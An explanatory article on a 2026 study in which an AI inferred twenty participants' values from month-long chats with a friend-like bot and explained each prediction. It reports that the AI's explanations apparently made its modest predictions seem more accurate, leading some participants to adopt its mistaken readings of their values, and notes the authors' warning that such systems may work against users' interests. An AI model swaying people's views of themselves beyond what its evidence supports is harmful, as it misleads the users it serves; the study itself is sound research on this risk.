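Some users ask a chatbot what it has concluded about them. Yun, Su and Wang (2026) studied how people react to the answer in *AI and My Values*. They recruited 20 people aged 20 to 29 through their own networks. The participants chatted for about a month with Day, a bot that behaved like a friend, and filled in a 57-item questionnaire about their values. An AI system then predicted each person's answers from the chats and explained every prediction.

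On average, 30 percent of the predictions were exactly right and 64 percent were within one point on a six-point scale. If both sides had answered at random, the figures would have been 17 and 44 percent, so the system had learned something, but not much. In a blind comparison, 15 of the 20 participants preferred the chart of values from their own questionnaire to the one from the AI. Even so, 13 finished the study convinced that AI can understand human values.

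The AI's explanations may have made its predictions seem more accurate than they were. One participant had rated the importance of national security as 5, but the AI predicted a 2 because the subject had never come up. The participant began to agree, saying, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." Others realised that they had misread a question, so changing their minds was not always a mistake. But users who accept a chatbot's account of their values may then act on it, and Yun and colleagues warn that a system can mirror someone's values perfectly and still work against their interests. Seventeen of the 20 participants worried about companies building such profiles.

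Yun and colleagues recommend that chatbots show how uncertain they are, give reasons against their own conclusions, and link each conclusion to the messages behind it. Users can ask for all of this themselves. One participant looked up why the AI had underestimated how much they valued wealth, and found a cheap kebab among its reasons.
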